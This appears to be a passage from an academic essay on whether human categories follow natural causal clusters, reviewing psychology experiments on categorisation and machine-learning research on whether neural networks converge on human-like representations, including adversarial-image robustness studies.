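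The preferred level also depends on the task. *Are There Kinds of Concepts?* (Medin, Lynch and Solomon, 2000) describes a study in which researchers asked American students and the Itza' Maya how confident they were that a new property of one member of a category would belong to all its members. The researchers expected confidence to drop sharply above the level at which members have most in common. In both groups, it dropped above the genus level, which includes categories such as beech and bass, even though American students usually call such things "tree" and "fish".

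The Itza' and the students may agree about where to generalise despite their very different experience of nature, but only the Itza' are likely to have found the clusters for themselves. The students in the 1976 study confused oaks with maples and made mistakes about all the fish. People who cannot tell an oak from a maple can hardly have learned from observation which properties oaks share. They probably know that English has separate words for the two trees and assume there is a good reason for it.

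Evidence from infants does not depend on words. According to Medin and colleagues, three- and four-month-olds who had seen several domestic cats showed renewed interest in dogs, birds and tigers, but not in new cats. Other infants, who had seen various mammals, showed renewed interest in birds and fish but not in new mammals. Infants can therefore pick up clusters at more than one level, and the examples they see affect which level they use. Two learners with equally good methods but different samples of animals might start with different categories.

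Mayr found that local bird names in New Guinea match zoological species almost one for one. A match this close is very unlikely to be a coincidence, and it is strong evidence against the view that people impose names on a continuum. But birds in a single valley are a favourable case. Intermediate populations of a species, where they exist, usually live somewhere else, so the gaps between local species are wide. Birds also recognise their mates largely by plumage and song, which people can see and hear. This one match shows that human categories can follow causal clusters very closely when the clusters are distinct and the people are attentive, but not how often this happens or whether a learner with different senses would distinguish the same species.

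### Children who infer against appearances

Kornblith's thesis implies that people expect members of a kind to share properties that are not obvious. In *Categories and induction in young children*, Gelman and Markman (1986) tested whether four-year-olds would infer an animal's properties from its kind when its appearance suggested a different answer. In one example, children saw a tropical fish, a dolphin and a shark that looked like the dolphin. The experimenter called both the tropical fish and the shark "fish", said that the tropical fish breathes underwater while the dolphin comes to the surface to breathe, and asked how the shark breathes.

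The children answered according to kind in 68% of cases, and in 73% in a repeat of the experiment with slightly different instructions. When the name and the appearance supported the same answer, they chose it 88% of the time. Children who received no information about the other animals were right 53% of the time, which is about chance. Adults who took a harder version of the test answered according to kind in 86% of cases.

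Another version used properties that depend on size or shape, such as weight. A tropical fish's weight, for example, is a poor guide to a shark's. The children then chose according to kind only 49% of the time, which suggests that they did not project every property equally. But they differed greatly from one another. Of the 20 children, four consistently followed appearance, four consistently followed the name even though it was a bad guide, and 12 showed no clear pattern. The ability that Kornblith's thesis requires seems to be present but unreliable at age four.

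Psychologists disagree about how much of the effect comes from hearing the same word twice. In a further test with 16 children, Gelman and Markman often used different words for members of a kind, such as "rabbit" and "bunny", and the children still followed the kind 63% of the time. Another 16 children, who had to make an arbitrary choice about which coloured dot to put on a picture, followed the kind 57% of the time. Only the first figure was significantly above chance, but the two are too close to settle the dispute.

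It matters more for convergence that an adult told the children which animals were fish. Gelman (2025), in *Childhood Essentialism*, a review of four decades of research, notes that young children categorising things for themselves typically rely on superficial features such as shape. They readily treat the categories they hear about as clusters, but they might not have found those categories alone. Without the word "fish", a child might well group the shark with the dolphin. That grouping also has a causal basis, since both animals need a streamlined body to swim fast.

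### Causal links and membership

If people think of categories as causal clusters, their beliefs about causes should affect what they count as members. In *Causal Categorization with Bayes Nets*, Bob Rehder taught 108 students about invented categories such as "Lake Victoria Shrimp". Each category had four typical features, such as a large amount of a certain neurotransmitter and an accelerated sleep cycle. One group learned that the first feature causes the other three, another learned that the first three all cause the fourth, and a control group learned only the features. The students then rated, from 0 to 100, how well each of the 16 possible combinations of features fitted the category.

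In the group that learned about a common cause, a shrimp with all four features scored 90.8, compared with 75.6 in the control group. A shrimp with the three effects but not their cause scored 39.4, compared with 67.6. That was lower than the 60.0 for a shrimp with none of the four features, a result that no rule that simply counts typical features could produce.

Rehder's explanation is that people ask how likely the category's causes are to produce a given combination. Let *c* be the probability that the cause is present, *m* the probability that it produces any one of its effects, and *b* the probability that something else produces that effect. The probability of the cause together with all three effects is

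*c*[1 − (1 − *m*)(1 − *b*)]³,

while the probability of the three effects without the cause is

(1 − *c*)*b*³.

The second probability is small unless other causes are common. Formulas of this type, with values fitted to each student, closely matched the average ratings for all 16 combinations.

The results also bear on the dispute between Boyd and Khalidi. The psychologist Woo-kyoung Ahn, whose work Medin and colleagues review, proposed that a feature matters more to category membership if people believe it causes the others. This would explain why people doubt that an animal with altered chromosomes is a goat, or that an object that cannot roll is a tyre. Ahn's proposal resembles Khalidi's idea that a kind has core properties from which the rest derive. But in Rehder's second group, where three features caused a fourth, the effect counted for more than any of its causes. The students seem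 to have judged whether the whole pattern of features made causal sense, which is closer to Boyd's theory.

These students never saw a shrimp, and the experimenter made up the causes. The experiment shows that people use causal beliefs to decide what belongs to a category, not that those beliefs are true. People who believe in the wrong mechanism would presumably be just as confident when they reject good members of a real kind.

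### What people call water

Whether people call a liquid "water" seems to depend on more than how much H₂O they think it contains, even though water has an exact chemical definition and so looks like a simple case of a human category that matches a natural kind. *Water Is Not H2O* (Malt, 1994) reports four experiments with a total of 159 undergraduates. Students estimated how much H₂O was in various liquids, including some that people call "water" and some that they do not. Their estimates did not account well for the names. For instance, they judged tea to be 91% H₂O but salt water only 83%. Other evidence from the study suggests that people also consider where a liquid comes from, where it is found and what they use it for.

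This is a problem for the view that people classify liquids purely by composition. It is less of a problem for a cluster theory, which allows other properties, such as source and use, to count. But source and use depend partly on human interests, so a learner that knew only chemistry might put weak tea with water and muddy water somewhere else.

Some of the confusion may come from using one word in two ways. Philosophers have long discussed an imaginary liquid that looks, tastes and quenches thirst exactly as water does but has a different chemical composition, and most have said that it is not water. But in four experiments reported in *Water is and is not H2O*, Tobia, Newman and Knobe found that ordinary people tended to agree that the liquid is water in one sense and not truly water in another. They conclude that people have two separate criteria, one for observable properties and one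 for deeper causes.

Two learners could therefore agree with people about "water" in different senses, one by observable properties and the other by composition. Peoples on different continents formed the idea of water separately, and they agreed by the observable criterion long before anyone knew about H₂O. On Earth the two criteria nearly always pick out the same liquid, because the composition causes the observable properties. They differ mainly for mixtures, where even a learner that had mastered the chemistry would need to know about human habits to predict what people call water.

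### Believing in hidden essences

The expectation that a kind's members share something hidden often goes further than a cluster theory would justify. Psychological essentialism is the intuitive belief that members of some categories have an underlying nature that makes them what they are. Gelman calls the essence a placeholder because people believe it exists without knowing what it is. She also stresses that essentialism is a theory about how people think, not about how the world is.

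Children show this belief by the age of four or five. They say that a rabbit raised by monkeys will still prefer carrots to bananas, and that a porcupine altered to look like a cactus is still a porcupine. They also tend to say that people from far away would be wrong to call a cat and a dog the same kind of animal, and one child explained that every dog has "the same stuff" inside.

Someone who only tracked the cluster could make the same prediction about the rabbit, since rabbits inherit ways of growing that do not depend on who raises them. But a person who believes in a wolf essence will expect a wolf hybrid either to have it or to lack it, while a person who tracks the cluster can accept that there may be no answer to whether the hybrid is a wolf. Biologists take the second view, because species have no inner property that all their members share.

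People are less certain about category boundaries than a belief in essences might suggest. In *Natural categories* (1978), 30 students judged twice whether one item belonged to the category named by the other, for 540 pairs such as apple and fruit. They were consistent about typical members, such as whether a chair is furniture. But they disagreed with one another about intermediate cases such as bookends, and often changed their answers the second time. A test of convergence therefore should not require a machine to agree with people more closely than they agree with one another or with their own earlier answers.

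Essentialism about people is a more serious problem for Kornblith's thesis. Studies find that people in very different cultures essentialise animal kinds but differ in which social groups they essentialise. In the United States, children's essentialism about race increased with age, while in Israel it decreased. Most Americans in one survey agreed that two people of the same race are always more genetically similar than two people of different races, which is false. People's readiness to expect hidden causes therefore works well for classifying animals, but it also leads them to see natural divisions where there are none.

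If two peoples are both biased toward seeing essences in groups, their agreement that a particular group has one may come from that bias. A learner without the bias could still share their category of jaguars, because the properties of jaguars do cluster. It might also discover that members of a caste tend to have similar jobs and incomes, since discrimination can create a cluster too. But it would have no reason to attribute those similarities to birth, and it would expect them to change if people treated the caste differently.

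### Categories with no single cluster

Many everyday categories do not follow a single causal cluster, though some come closer than others. Trees come fairly close. An oak is more closely related to a cucumber than to a pine, so common descent does not explain what trees have in common. But distantly related plants have evolved tall, woody stems because height helps them compete for light. The students in the 1976 study could also name ten properties of trees in general. A learner would have good reason to group trees together if it were interested in forests, but not if it were interested only in ancestry.

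Weeds are plants that grow where people do not want them, so a poppy can be a weed in a wheat field and a flower in a garden. The category still partly follows a causal cluster, because digging and ploughing favour plants that grow quickly and produce many seeds. A learner that studied disturbed soil might group these plants together without knowing what gardeners want. Its category would include many weeds but leave out an unwanted oak seedling in a flower bed.

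Pieces of jewellery have much less in common. A gold ring, a string of shells and a plastic bracelet differ in composition and origin, and are alike mainly in that people wear them as ornaments. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou studied still looser categories that people create for a purpose, such as things to take out of the house in a fire. Medin and colleagues note that the members of such categories are not especially similar. Children, passports and photographs, for example, have little in common except that most people would save them from a fire.

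Colours raise a different problem, because they divide a continuous range and human eyes partly determine where the divisions fall. Bees can see ultraviolet light, so flowers that look alike to us may look different to them. Emeralds are reliably green, but green things in general are not a cluster, because we can infer little else about something from its being green unless we know what kind of thing it is.

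Cluster theories therefore predict different amounts of agreement for different human categories. The table ranks some of them roughly, for a learner that has good data about the things themselves but no contact with people:

| Human category | Why its members are alike | Expected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Gold, copper | Their composition causes most of their other properties | Very high, if the learner studies substances |
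| Jaguar, local species of bird | Descent, interbreeding, development and selection | High, except for hybrids and newly separated populations |
| Water | Its composition, and for mixtures also source and use | High for the pure substance, lower for mixtures |
| Tree | Unrelated plants evolved similar ways to reach light | Moderate, depending on the learner's interests |
| Chair, hammer | People copy designs that suit human bodies and tasks | Moderate, if the learner meets many artefacts |
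| Weed | Human aims, and partly the effects of disturbing soil | Low, with some overlap |
| Green | Human eyes divide a continuous range | Low, unless the learner has similar senses |
| Jewellery, things to save from a fire | Human purposes | Very low |

The lower rows would change if the learner also had to predict what people do. It would need the category "jewellery" to predict what a shop will charge for a string of shells, and "weed" to predict which plants a gardener will pull up, because people's use of these categories helps cause their behaviour. A learner that studied people closely enough might acquire nearly all our categories, including those that reflect no division in nature independent of us.

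## Agreement and disagreement between networks and people

Researchers can test convergence directly on artificial neural networks, because they choose each network's training data and can train as many networks as they like. Making the networks independent of people is harder, because people take the photographs and write the text that networks learn from, and often supply labels such as "dog". A network trained on unlabelled images is therefore better evidence about whether independent learners converge than one trained on human categories, though people usually took those images too.

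### How to compare two networks

A network turns each input, such as a photograph, into a long list of numbers, and each layer produces a new list from the previous one. Each layer's list is its representation of the photograph. We can think of this list as a point in a space like Gärdenfors's conceptual spaces, but with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The dimensions of one network's space need not correspond to those of another's, so researchers give both networks the same photographs and compare how the two spaces arrange them, rather than comparing the lists directly.

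One measure counts shared neighbours. Suppose networks A and B process the same *n* photographs. For each photograph *i*, let *N*ᴬ(*i*) be the *k* photographs closest to it in A's space, and *N*ᴮ(*i*) the *k* closest in B's. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average share of neighbours that the two networks have in common:

score = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*N*ᴬ(*i*) ∩ *N*ᴮ(*i*)| / *k*.

If the three photographs nearest to a jaguar show a leopard, a puma and a lion in A's space, and the same leopard and puma but a tapir in B's, the jaguar contributes 2/3 to the average. If every photograph had the same neighbours in both spaces, the score would be 1. Two unrelated networks would score about *k*/(*n* − 1), which is just under 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 photographs.

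Another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the two networks' similarities for every pair of photographs, not just the close ones. It equals 1 when the two tables of similarities match apart from their overall scale.

A high score on either measure does not show that two networks share categories. Suppose every photograph of a dog or a wolf has the same neighbours in both networks. One network may still leave a wide gap between the two animals while the other leaves almost none, and one may label a husky "dog" while the other labels it "wolf". A network may also contain the information needed for a category without using it, just as Bob could have sorted his beetles into Alice's two kinds but had no need to.

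### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The current debate began when Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks with different designs, tasks and types of data are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. Photographs and sentences are like shadows of the same world, and the hypothesis is that networks that learn enough about either will come to represent that world in the same way.

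Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models. Those that did well on a range of visual tasks had similar representations, while the weak ones differed from one another. They also compared vision models with language models, giving the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the pictures' captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its arrangement of the captions matched the vision models' arrangement of the pictures.

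The highest neighbour score between language and vision models was only 0.16, meaning that a picture and its caption have, on average, fewer than two of their ten nearest neighbours in common. That is many times what chance would produce, so the models clearly agree to some extent. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the score reflects poor agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to reach the best representation, and networks tend to settle on simple solutions. The first reason supports the second premise of the argument for convergence. That premise fails for a predictor as narrow as a tide table, and Huh and colleagues accept that special-purpose systems might not converge.

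They also prove a result about an idealised world made up of separate events. Suppose a learner has to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs that do not. In the best solution, the similarity of two observations *a* and *b* is, apart from a constant,

log [P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) P(*b*))],

where P(*a*, *b*) is the probability that they occur close together. The formula measures how much more often *a* and *b* go together than they would by chance. If a camera and a microphone each gave a distinct record of every event, a learner with only the camera and a learner with only the microphone would end up with the same similarities.

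Real sensors lose information. A photograph cannot convey a belief in freedom of speech, to use the paper's example, and touch can reveal an object's shape but not its colour. In a preliminary test, longer and more descriptive captions matched the pictures better than short ones, as we would expect if missing information limits agreement.

Even in the idealised world, the formula concerns observations that occur near one another, not properties that occur together in one individual, so the result is not really about kinds. The formula could make a dinner fork more similar to a plate than to a garden fork. A learner with these similarities would know a lot about which things are found together, but might not group them as a cluster theorist would.

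*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but calls the Platonic explanation unmotivated. It objects that the statistical model of reality Huh and colleagues describe is not a representation, so representations could not converge on it. The objection is partly about words, since two networks could still come to encode the same statistics. How much the networks have in common is a more pressing question.

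### Correcting for chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger networks can look more alike simply because they are larger. CKA gives high scores even to unrelated networks when their representations have many dimensions and researchers use few photographs. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to match by luck. Capable networks are usually wider and deeper, so either effect could be mistaken for convergence.

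Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions so that each picture had the wrong one. They repeated the comparison many times this way and counted only the similarity that exceeded nearly all of the shuffled results. They applied this method to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 captioned pictures.

The correction lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score from 0.86 to 0.45, but the corresponding correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" version of the hypothesis, in which networks converge on which things are near each other but not on the distances between them. They present this as a refinement, not a refutation, because networks that agreed on all distances would also agree on neighbours.

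In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) rank standards of agreement from weak to strong. They point out that the Platonic hypothesis claims the strongest kind of agreement, but the evidence for it comes from shared neighbours, one of the weakest kinds.

This matters for cluster theories because a kind involves more than local resemblance. Networks that agree on neighbours will probably agree that one jaguar is like another. But we could expect them to divide animals in the same places only if they also agreed about where the gaps between kinds are. The evidence that remains after the correction fits agreement about typical members much better than agreement about boundaries.

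### Untrained networks that resemble one another

Networks might also be alike because people build them in similar ways. Usama and Chang (2026) tested this in *Convergence Without Understanding* by comparing language models with untrained copies, whose internal connections still had random strengths. They gave 14 models 800 questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The average CKA score was 0.864 between two untrained models and 0.612 between two trained ones.

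Usama and Chang conclude that models start out similar and become less so with training, and that the remaining similarity comes from shared design and shared data, not from a common model of reality. The models are all transformers, which combine information from the words of a text in much the same way whatever the strengths of their connections. Two questions with many words in common may therefore have similar representations even in an untrained network.

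The CKA figures alone would be weak evidence, because these models' spaces have more dimensions than there were questions, and Gröger and colleagues found inflated scores under that condition. But the neighbour scores, which are much less affected by this problem, also fell, from 0.592 in untrained models to 0.435 in trained ones. A greater concern is that the same paper elsewhere reports average CKA scores between 0.83 and 0.90 for the trained models. That would make them about as alike as the untrained ones, so the result seems to depend heavily on which layers and questions go into the average.

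The comparison also doesn't show that trained models are alike for the same reason as untrained ones. Untrained models might be similar because they reflect which words a question contains, and trained models because they reflect its topic. Separating these explanations would require comparing questions that share a topic but few words.

Other results in the paper help show whether models that represent a question similarly also treat it similarly. Usama and Chang divided each model at the first layer from which a simple classifier could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The average similarity score was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. Models were also more alike on questions that most of them got wrong than on questions that most got right, but the reverse was true in mathematics. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods,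 so models that succeed have to work in similar ways.

A further test used a classifier trained on one model to predict, from a second model's representations, whether the second model would be right. The classifier succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common result. Removing the relevant information from a model's representations changed between 1.5% and 5.5% of its answers. The shared information was therefore slight and had little effect on the models' answers.

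These models have 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. Stronger models might agree more. But the study shows that a similarity score means little unless it is compared with the score of untrained networks of the same design.

### Judgements of similarity

To compare networks with people, psychologists often show people pictures of three objects, such as a gorilla, an engine and a stick of asparagus, and ask which is the odd one out. The task doesn't use category names. The largest collection has about 4.7 million choices by 12,340 people and covers 1,854 types of object. Researchers use the choices to estimate how similar people find any two objects, rank all the pairs from most to least similar, and check how well the ranking matches a network's.

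In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) used this collection to study how finely a network should sort images to resemble people. They trained hundreds of networks on ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, but replaced the original labels with between 2 and 64 broad classes. To create the classes, they found the direction in which an existing network's representations of the photographs varied most, and split the photographs in half along it. Splitting along the next two directions as well gave eight classes.

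Networks trained on eight classes matched people's judgements better than networks of the same design trained on all 1,000 categories. The advantage held for 82% of the objects and across several network designs. An eight-class network trained on only 10,000 photographs also matched people better than a 1,000-category network trained on all of them. With classes derived from CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions, an eight-class network matched people better than every existing model in the comparison, including CLIP itself and DINO models, which learn from images without labels or text.

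This result fits poorly with the idea that harder tasks force networks towards a shared representation. Learning to distinguish 1,000 classes is harder than learning to distinguish eight, but it made the networks less like people. However, the broad classes had to reflect more than superficial features of the images. When Mehta and Bonner based the classes on raw pixels, which mostly reflect brightness and contrast, the networks resembled activity in the higher visual areas of people and macaques even less than an untrained network did.

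The networks were not independent of people. CLIP was trained on captions written by people, so classes derived from it may reflect human categories. Mehta and Bonner saw similar trends with classes taken from DINOv3, which was trained without labels or captions, so direct copying is a less likely explanation. But people had chosen the ImageNet photographs to illustrate 1,000 named categories, so human interests still determined what the networks saw.

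The test also favours broad distinctions. Three objects from a list of 1,854 will usually belong to different groups, and a learner can pick the odd one out by telling animals, food and vehicles apart. A network could do well without distinguishing jaguars from pumas. The study therefore provides more evidence about categories like "furniture" and "animal" than about the middle level at which people usually name things.

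*Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (2026) concentrates on models that learn without labels. It uses the models' representations to predict people's reaction times in a task about which parts of an image belong to the same object. DINO models did best. A learner has to separate objects from their surroundings before it can sort them, so this is evidence of agreement at an earlier step than categorisation.

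*Your Self-Supervised Projection Head Captures Object Co-Occurrence Statistics* (2026) reports that people tended to judge objects as more similar if the objects often appeared in the same scenes, with a rank correlation of 0.374. Network layers that captured which objects appear together also tended to match human judgements well. Some of the agreement between people and networks about similarity may therefore reflect which objects are found together, in a kitchen for example, rather than what kind of thing each object is. The correlation is modest, though, so much of the similarity people see may have other sources.

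People's standard of similarity varies, so a network has no single standard to match. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) cites the psychologist Amos Tversky's evidence that similarity judgements depend on context and can be asymmetric, so that *a* seems more like *b* than *b* like *a*. The study adds a context image to the odd-one-out task, and models that use context match people's judgements better. A network that agrees with the average judgement may therefore be agreeing with a mixture of standards.

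### Altered images

Networks and people usually classify ordinary photographs the same way, but it is easy to make them disagree on purpose. An adversarial example is a picture with small changes chosen to make a network misclassify it. In a standard test, each colour value of a pixel can change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. People barely notice the difference, but a network may confidently classify a dog as a car.

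Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, distinguish agreement in most cases from agreement in all cases. New photographs and random noise test only the first, while testing the second requires a deliberate search for disagreements. They also found that the middle layers of a fooled network mostly kept the features of the original object, so simple classifiers attached to those layers could still identify it. Much of the network's representation could therefore stay the same while the category it finally assigned changed.

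Fort and Lakshminarayanan thought networks might be easy to fool because they learn from fixed grids of pixels, while people see things at many distances and degrees of blur. They trained networks on four versions of each picture at once, 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels wide, with random noise and small shifts. They combined predictions from several layers so that fooling one layer would not be enough. Among their systems with no special training on images altered to fool them, the best classified about 72% of such images correctly in a set with ten categories, and about 48% in a set with a hundred. The changes that fooled the system often made sense to people. For example, an alteration to turn a cloud into a mountain added a dark outline and made the white parts look like snow.

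The improvement was much smaller than it first appeared. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that the system made it hard for standard attack programs to find changes that would fool it. Attacks designed to get around this cut accuracy from 48% to 14% on the larger set of categories and from 62% to 11% on the smaller one. Ordinary networks score close to zero under such attacks, so the method may still help a little. But the human-like mistakes are weaker evidence than they seemed, because stronger attacks might fool the network with changes that mean nothing to people.

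A more common defence is to include altered images, with their correct labels, in the training set. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested four of the best classifiers that resist such alterations. For each of the six pairs, the researchers generated images that the two networks classified very differently, and asked people to classify them too. The researchers concluded that the networks' category boundaries were still "markedly misaligned" with human ones.

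Networks can become more like one another without becoming more like us. In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025), nine networks with this kind of training were highly consistent with one another but had little in common with activity in the visual cortex of macaques. This resembles a case in which learners satisfy the third premise of the argument for convergence but not the fourth. However, the networks had all trained on the same images, so their consistency is not strong support for the third premise.

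A network's category and the human category "dog" can agree on every photograph anyone has taken and still differ on images that no camera has produced, much as Goodman's "green" and "grue" agree on every emerald examined before *t*. The range of such images is enormous. According to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), the set of images that a network confidently assigns to a category has orders of magnitude more dimensions than the set of natural images that people assign to it. Researchers can expose the network's mistake at any time by making the images they need, whereas the grue-bleen learner's mistake stays hidden until *t*.

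A learner that tracked the cluster of properties behind "dog" should be hard to fool with faint noise, because the noise doesn't change a dog's shape, fur or posture, each of which indicates that it is a dog. Ordinary networks are easily fooled this way, so they seem to rely partly on patterns that accompany dogs in photographs but have no role in keeping a dog's properties together. This is good evidence that a learner can predict ordinary cases very well, as the second premise requires, without having the human category.

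### Rival explanations of the agreement

The experiments show partial agreement, which researchers explain in at least four ways besides the Platonic hypothesis. These explanations differ over what we would have to change to make the agreement disappear.

According to John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, the physical world has summaries, such as the temperature of a gas, that are useful for prediction almost regardless of who uses them. Many types of learner should find these summaries, which should include most of the things people have everyday concepts for. The theorem about natural latents supports the first part of this, but only for learners whose predictions match exactly. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxes a similar requirement for learners that model how the world responds to their actions. If two such learners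 make close enough predictions, and their models are linear and as small as possible, the models nearly correspond. Without restrictions on the type of model, learners can make the same predictions using models that do not correspond even approximately.

If cluster theories are right, we should look for natural abstractions wherever causes keep many properties together. To distinguish the hypothesis from its rivals, we would need a learner that finds familiar categories even though its senses, data and design differ from ours. Researchers could leave ultrasonic recorders running in a forest, train a network on the unlabelled recordings, and check whether its groups of calls match the bat species that zoologists recognise by anatomy. A close match would be hard to explain by shared eyesight or by photographers' choice of subjects.

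According to the convergent abstraction hypothesis, learners that face similar problems and data may arrive at similar concepts, much as sharks and dolphins evolved similar shapes because both need to swim fast. A change in the learners' design or training may break the agreement, just as squid, which have no backbone, evolved a very different shape for life in the same water. Supporters cited Fort and Lakshminarayanan's networks as an example, because training at several resolutions appeared to make the networks' categories much more like human ones. The later attacks weaken that example but not the general idea.

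Boyd's theory already makes a category depend on what its users want to predict or explain, so cluster theorists can easily accept this hypothesis. They would add that some agreements should be less fragile than others, because a category indicated by many different properties can still be identified without some of them. Researchers could test the hypothesis by keeping the data fixed and varying only the networks' design or training. If equally good predictors then formed different categories, that would be evidence against both the natural abstraction hypothesis and any explanation that appealed only to shared data.

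Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, borrow the biologists' term *Umwelt* for the part of the world that an animal can sense and act on. Bees, for instance, see ultraviolet but not red. Bosch and colleagues argue that learners agree to the extent that their senses, goals, resources and surroundings overlap, and that many differences are useful adaptations, not failures to find the best representation. They note that standard vision networks rely more on texture, while people rely more on overall shape. If all capable learners were approaching one ideal representation, we would expect their remaining differences to look more like random errors.

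This is close to the pluralism of philosophers such as Dupré, though cluster theories would limit it. A bee and a person may group flowers differently, but each grouping can support predictions only if the properties it uses occur together. The distinctive claim of the Umwelt hypothesis is that the differences are useful. Suppose many networks learned to use ultraviolet images to find nectar, and all differed from human judgements in the same way. If training them to agree with people made them worse at finding nectar, that would support the hypothesis. If it did not, the difference would look more like an accident of design, which the convergent abstraction hypothesis allows for.

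Other critics think that the agreement mainly reflects what people put into the networks. Photographs and text show the world at a human scale, through instruments that people designed, and with a bias towards things that people find interesting. Work by Li and colleagues, which Usama and Chang cite, found that overlap in data and tasks makes models more alike. Huh and colleagues acknowledge a related bias, that researchers often try to build systems that perform as people do. They also mention that designs tend to succeed if they suit the available hardware, which is another reason for networks to resemble one another. *The Concept of Representation in ML* suggests that a stronger version of the Platonic hypothesis would require looking at how networks use their representations in particular tasks.

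People's choice of training data can explain which clusters of properties a network encounters, but not why those properties cluster. Photographers may take far more pictures of dogs than of beetles, yet they don't make a dog's properties occur together. Training the same design of network on images from cameras that take pictures at random times and places could separate the influence of people's choices from that of causal clusters. If the network still grouped jaguars as people do but no longer grouped jewellery, causal clusters would be the better explanation. If it lost both categories despite seeing many examples of each, the earlier agreement would probably have come from how people choose and frame their pictures.
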